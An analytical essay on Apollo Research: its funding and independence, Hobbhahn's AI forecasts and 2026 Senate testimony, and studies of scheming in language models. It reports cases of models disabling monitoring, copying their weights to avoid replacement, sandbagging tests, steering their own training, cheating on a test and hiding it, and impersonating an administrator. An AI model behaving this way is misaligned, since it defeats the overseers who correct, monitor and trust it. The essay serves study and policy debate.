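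Donors had paid for Apollo's early research through a non-profit, so it would have been unfair for the new company to take it without paying. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price, which Apollo has not published. The non-profit is to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, for example on the wider field of evaluations or research into governing loss of control.

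### Paid by the companies it tests

None of this removes the incentive the founders worried about most. Apollo has received income from frontier AI companies since 2024, well before it became a PBC, so operating as a non-profit had not prevented the conflict of interest either.

Apollo Research set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the change. It generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

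These rules work well against obvious conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report or an evaluator who owns the client's shares. They work less well when Apollo wants repeat business, because a company can pay in full for an unwelcome report and then hire another evaluator next time. The published rules also don't cover whether Apollo may sell Watcher to a company whose models it is testing. Accounting firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited.

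Outside criticism has focused on evaluators as a group. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that Apollo, METR and the UK government's AI institute are not independent. AI companies decide whether and when evaluators get access and what they must keep confidential. The adviser reports hearing from insiders that they would lose that access if they made public criticisms. The adviser also objects to staff moving between evaluators and AI companies, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded both Apollo and OpenAI.

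The point about access is strong, and applies however Apollo is incorporated. Apollo's home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, while Apollo is preparing to publish findings about OpenAI. But Meinke publicly complained in December about the scope of that assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators are afraid to criticise. The essay's claim that evaluators test for free is also wrong, at least in Apollo's case, though being paid hardly makes Apollo more independent. One commenter replied that regulators and banks also exchange staff, because expertise is rare, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do.

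Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, although the ControlAI adviser thinks AI might well cause human extinction and Bak-Coleman calls predictions that it is about to destroy humanity "crank claims". Bak-Coleman finds that evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The funding part of this fits Apollo's early history. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and Tallinn together supplied more than four fifths of the money Apollo raised in 2023.

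Neither critic discusses Apollo's change into a PBC, and there seems to be no detailed independent criticism of it. Taking investors' money makes Apollo less reliant on that small circle of donors. But it also gives Apollo shareholders who will eventually want a return, and some of the most likely buyers of its work are the companies it exists to check.

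## What Hobbhahn has said about AI risk

Before he founded Apollo, Hobbhahn was predicting that very capable AI would arrive soon. These forecasts were his own, and they went further than anything the founders wrote together in 2023. They may partly explain why the founders were in a hurry to hire and raise money.

### Forecasts from before Apollo

His starting point was Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how much computing this would take, using biological comparisons such as the amount a human brain does while growing up. The forecast date is then the first year *t* in which

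*S*(*t*) × *H*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) ≥ *C*

where *S* is the money someone will spend on a single training run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, *A* is how much further each operation goes thanks to better algorithms, and *C* is the computing needed with the algorithms of 2020.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Hobbhahn argued that the report gave too little weight to early dates. One reason was that he expected *A* to grow faster. Small differences in its growth rate compound. If the computing needed for a given result halves every two and a half years, *A* grows 16-fold in a decade, but if it halves every year, *A* grows about a thousandfold. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for rates that are uncertain and change over time. He said he had collected his disagreements before he found that they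 led to earlier dates.

Hobbhahn was right about the algorithms. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that most of the report's assumptions had held up but that its central forecast, the 2050s, was no longer plausible. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, singled out Hobbhahn's critique as especially good, but noted that Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra. Hobbhahn's forecast was far from the one in Cotra's report, but by 2022 she had moved her own to 2040, which was not very far from his.

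At the end of 2022, his own median was about 2036. *The next decades might be wild* (2022) is his speculative story about how the world might change if that date was right. By early April 2023 he thought the story's events unfolded too slowly. He expected many of the events he had set in the 2030s to happen before 2030, and in his median scenario an AI would effectively run a large multinational company like Google, regardless of who was legally in charge.

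In December 2023, Hobbhahn added a note to the Bio Anchors post putting his median at 2030 or earlier, a shift of at least six years in twelve months. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 during that time was a good reason to update, but a forecast that can move so far in a year should have wide error bars.

### What he and Apollo said in 2023

Apollo was more restrained in its launch post, saying that it expected models to become capable of serious harm but giving no date. Its aim of making developers show that their models are safe seems much more urgent if models will reach that point in less than seven years, as Hobbhahn personally thought by the end of the year, than if they will take thirty.

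He made the case for regulation in an interview with the British magazine Prospect shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. He worried that everyone would shake hands, pose for photographs and go home, which he said would be "a really big disaster". He also explained that the organisation is named after the god Apollo, whom the founders associated with truth and light, and that interpretability is a bit like bringing light into a black box.

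In the article, the chief executive of Anthropic puts the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for humanity at "between 10 and 25 per cent". Hobbhahn did not give a probability in the interview.

### A plan for short timelines

In January 2025 Hobbhahn posted *What's the short timeline plan?* on LessWrong, again as a personal opinion. He thought it plausible that AI could replace the top researchers at a leading AI company by about 2027, and complained that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case.

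His own sketch starts from two minimum requirements. The company must keep the model's weights secure from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully. People would use that AI to align its successors, so if it were working against them, they could end up with a line of models that only appear safe.

Hobbhahn assumed that no major breakthrough in safety would arrive in time, so he relied on methods that already partly worked. He said developers should keep models' written reasoning legible and faithful to what the model is doing, monitor that reasoning, improve tests for scheming, and limit what a misaligned model could do. He put interpretability, which had been half of Apollo's research plan two years earlier, in a second tier of work that might not produce results soon enough.

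### The Senate testimony

Hobbhahn testified to a US Senate subcommittee as Apollo's chief executive on 30 September 2026. The hearing followed an incident in July, when about 700 AI agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

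In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn defines scheming much as Apollo had before, as a model knowingly deceiving people to pursue its own goals. He argues that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than researchers are learning to align them. Anthropic's Claude sped up a small model's training code 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

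These are impressive examples of capability, but Hobbhahn's argument compares how fast capabilities and alignment are improving, and he measured only capabilities. There is no accepted measure of how fast alignment is improving. His argument about detection was stronger, because the usual ways of catching a misaligned model work less well as models improve.

Hobbhahn's concerns include models' growing situational awareness and the increasing difficulty of reading their reasoning. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English. He called training another model to translate it "a very brittle solution", presumably because nobody could check the translation.

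The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has since reached a similar view. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* summarises four requests Hobbhahn made to Congress. He said developers should have to admit embedded evaluators, monitor and control their models to prevent harm, and keep the models' reasoning in a form people can read. He also said AI training should become more like other kinds of engineering, so that people can predict when a model will misbehave.

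The third step may already be late, judging by his answer to Gallego. Congress could fund the fourth, a research goal, but could hardly require it. The first two would also increase demand for the evaluations and monitoring that Apollo sells. That doesn't make those two steps wrong, and he held similar views when Apollo was a non-profit, but senators had reason to want the same advice from people who don't sell these services.

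He also said that AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another witness, estimated in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 was about 50%. The two forecasts are not quite independent, since Hobbhahn had thanked Kokotajlo for feedback on the Bio Anchors post.

### Where others at the hearing disagreed

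Most of the disagreement was about remedies. Kokotajlo wanted to slow the companies down. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%. Hobbhahn's four steps would let the companies continue at their own speed as long as someone monitored them properly.

The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was unsure that AI would cause human extinction and focused on who pays for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned a bill making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor, supported strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was at fault. He noted that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is a problem when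 the hacker is a program.

Liability would give companies a reason to be careful even when no evaluator is present. But it works poorly against the danger Hobbhahn described, because people don't sue over deception they haven't noticed.

Several senators worried about China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, stressed the need to stay competitive, and Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

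This objection is stronger against Kokotajlo's proposal than against Hobbhahn's. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that safety testing would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a leading model, or perhaps 1% counting delay and complexity. Embedded evaluators might cost more, but probably not enough to decide a race with China.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, had the more ordinary worry that AI made attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, even if the attacks were not necessarily new. He described an AI-assisted attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively, and none of Hobbhahn's four steps would help them do so.

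### Testing the prediction

In December 2024, Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues, including Hobbhahn, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The paper was Apollo's first strong evidence that models had become able to scheme.

Apollo's researchers gave six models a goal and put them in simulated workplaces where scheming would help achieve it. In one scenario, a model told to promote renewable energy no matter what comes across its developers' plan to replace it with a model that has other priorities. It can then copy what appear to be its own weights over the new model's. Other scenarios gave models a chance to switch off monitoring, secretly change data, or fail a test on purpose.

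OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each schemed in at least one scenario, while the sixth model, GPT-4o, did not. The more drastic acts were rare. According to OpenAI's report, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs and to copy its weights in 2%, and it manipulated data in 19%. But after o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

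The arithmetic result is the hardest to dismiss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the multiplication problems right when it had a reason to do well, but only 34% when it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also underperformed in versions where the researchers gave them no goal.

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a second study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, in which Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues tried to train the behaviour away. They taught o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, a set of written principles against covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested both models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were deliberately unlike the training.

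They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, which is a broader category than scheming.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

At least part of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions may have come from models getting better at recognising tests rather than becoming more honest. The models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. When the researchers intervened on this awareness, they found that it reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not determine how much of the fall this explained.

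The same study gives some support to Hobbhahn's "Minus 12 months". Parts of o3's reasoning used words like "vantage" and "overshadow" where their ordinary meanings make no sense. The researchers had relied on readable reasoning to detect test awareness in the models, so the next study of this kind will be harder.

### Is it only role-play?

The best-known critique of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues, a group mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute. It compares the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers reported striking episodes of apes signing, but later analysis suggested that one famous chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly copied his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research makes similar mistakes, because it relies on anecdotes, lacks a clear theory, and is too quick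 to attribute human motives to a model.

In these experiments, if researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then leave a memo about its replacement and an unlocked server where it can find them, the model may just be continuing the story they started. GPT-4 may have done the same when it hid its insider trade. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns more gently that people easily misread such staged results as evidence that AI systems in everyday use are plotting against them.

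A model playing an evil AI can still do real damage if it has access to real systems, as people often reply, but this doesn't help predict what the model will do next. A model acting out a story should stop when the story changes, whereas one with a lasting hidden aim would look for another opportunity.

The 2025 study better answers at least the simple version of the objection, that models misbehaved because they recognised a staged scenario and played the role it gave them. If that were true, awareness of being tested should have increased covert actions, but it reduced them. The study also answers much of the complaint about anecdotes, since it reports rates across many environments and compares models before and after training.

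Events in 2026 weakened the objection further. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone having scripted it. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that they imitated the administrator's account by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to the word "rogue" as misleading anthropomorphism, but the imitation was deceptive whether or not that word applies.

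The part of the objection about motives still holds. The Hugging Face agents seem to have wanted to do well on a test and avoid getting caught cheating, which is bad but doesn't require a lasting plan against their developers. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, by the pseudonymous N8 Programs (2026), describes other recent cases as "sparks of scheming", including GPT-6 Astra deliberately doing poor work on safety research and Claude Fable 5.2 trying to steer its own training to preserve its values, but finds no typical malicious schemer behind them. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, for instance, reasoned that dishonest shortcuts might contaminate its training data and decided to behave well. A model that manages its own training for kind reasons is still a problem for anyone trying to correct it, though it differs from the model the founders described in 2023.

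The complaint about loose terms also still applies, and Apollo has partly accepted it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published the day after the hearing, acknowledges that people have used "scheming" for a range of phenomena. Apollo now asks the narrower question behind its OpenAI pilot, whether models try to subvert their own developers. The experiments have shown that models can scheme, as the founders predicted, but they haven't shown that any model has a lasting misaligned aim of its own. In his testimony, Hobbhahn still treated that as a future possibility, warning that misaligned agents "could become competent schemers".
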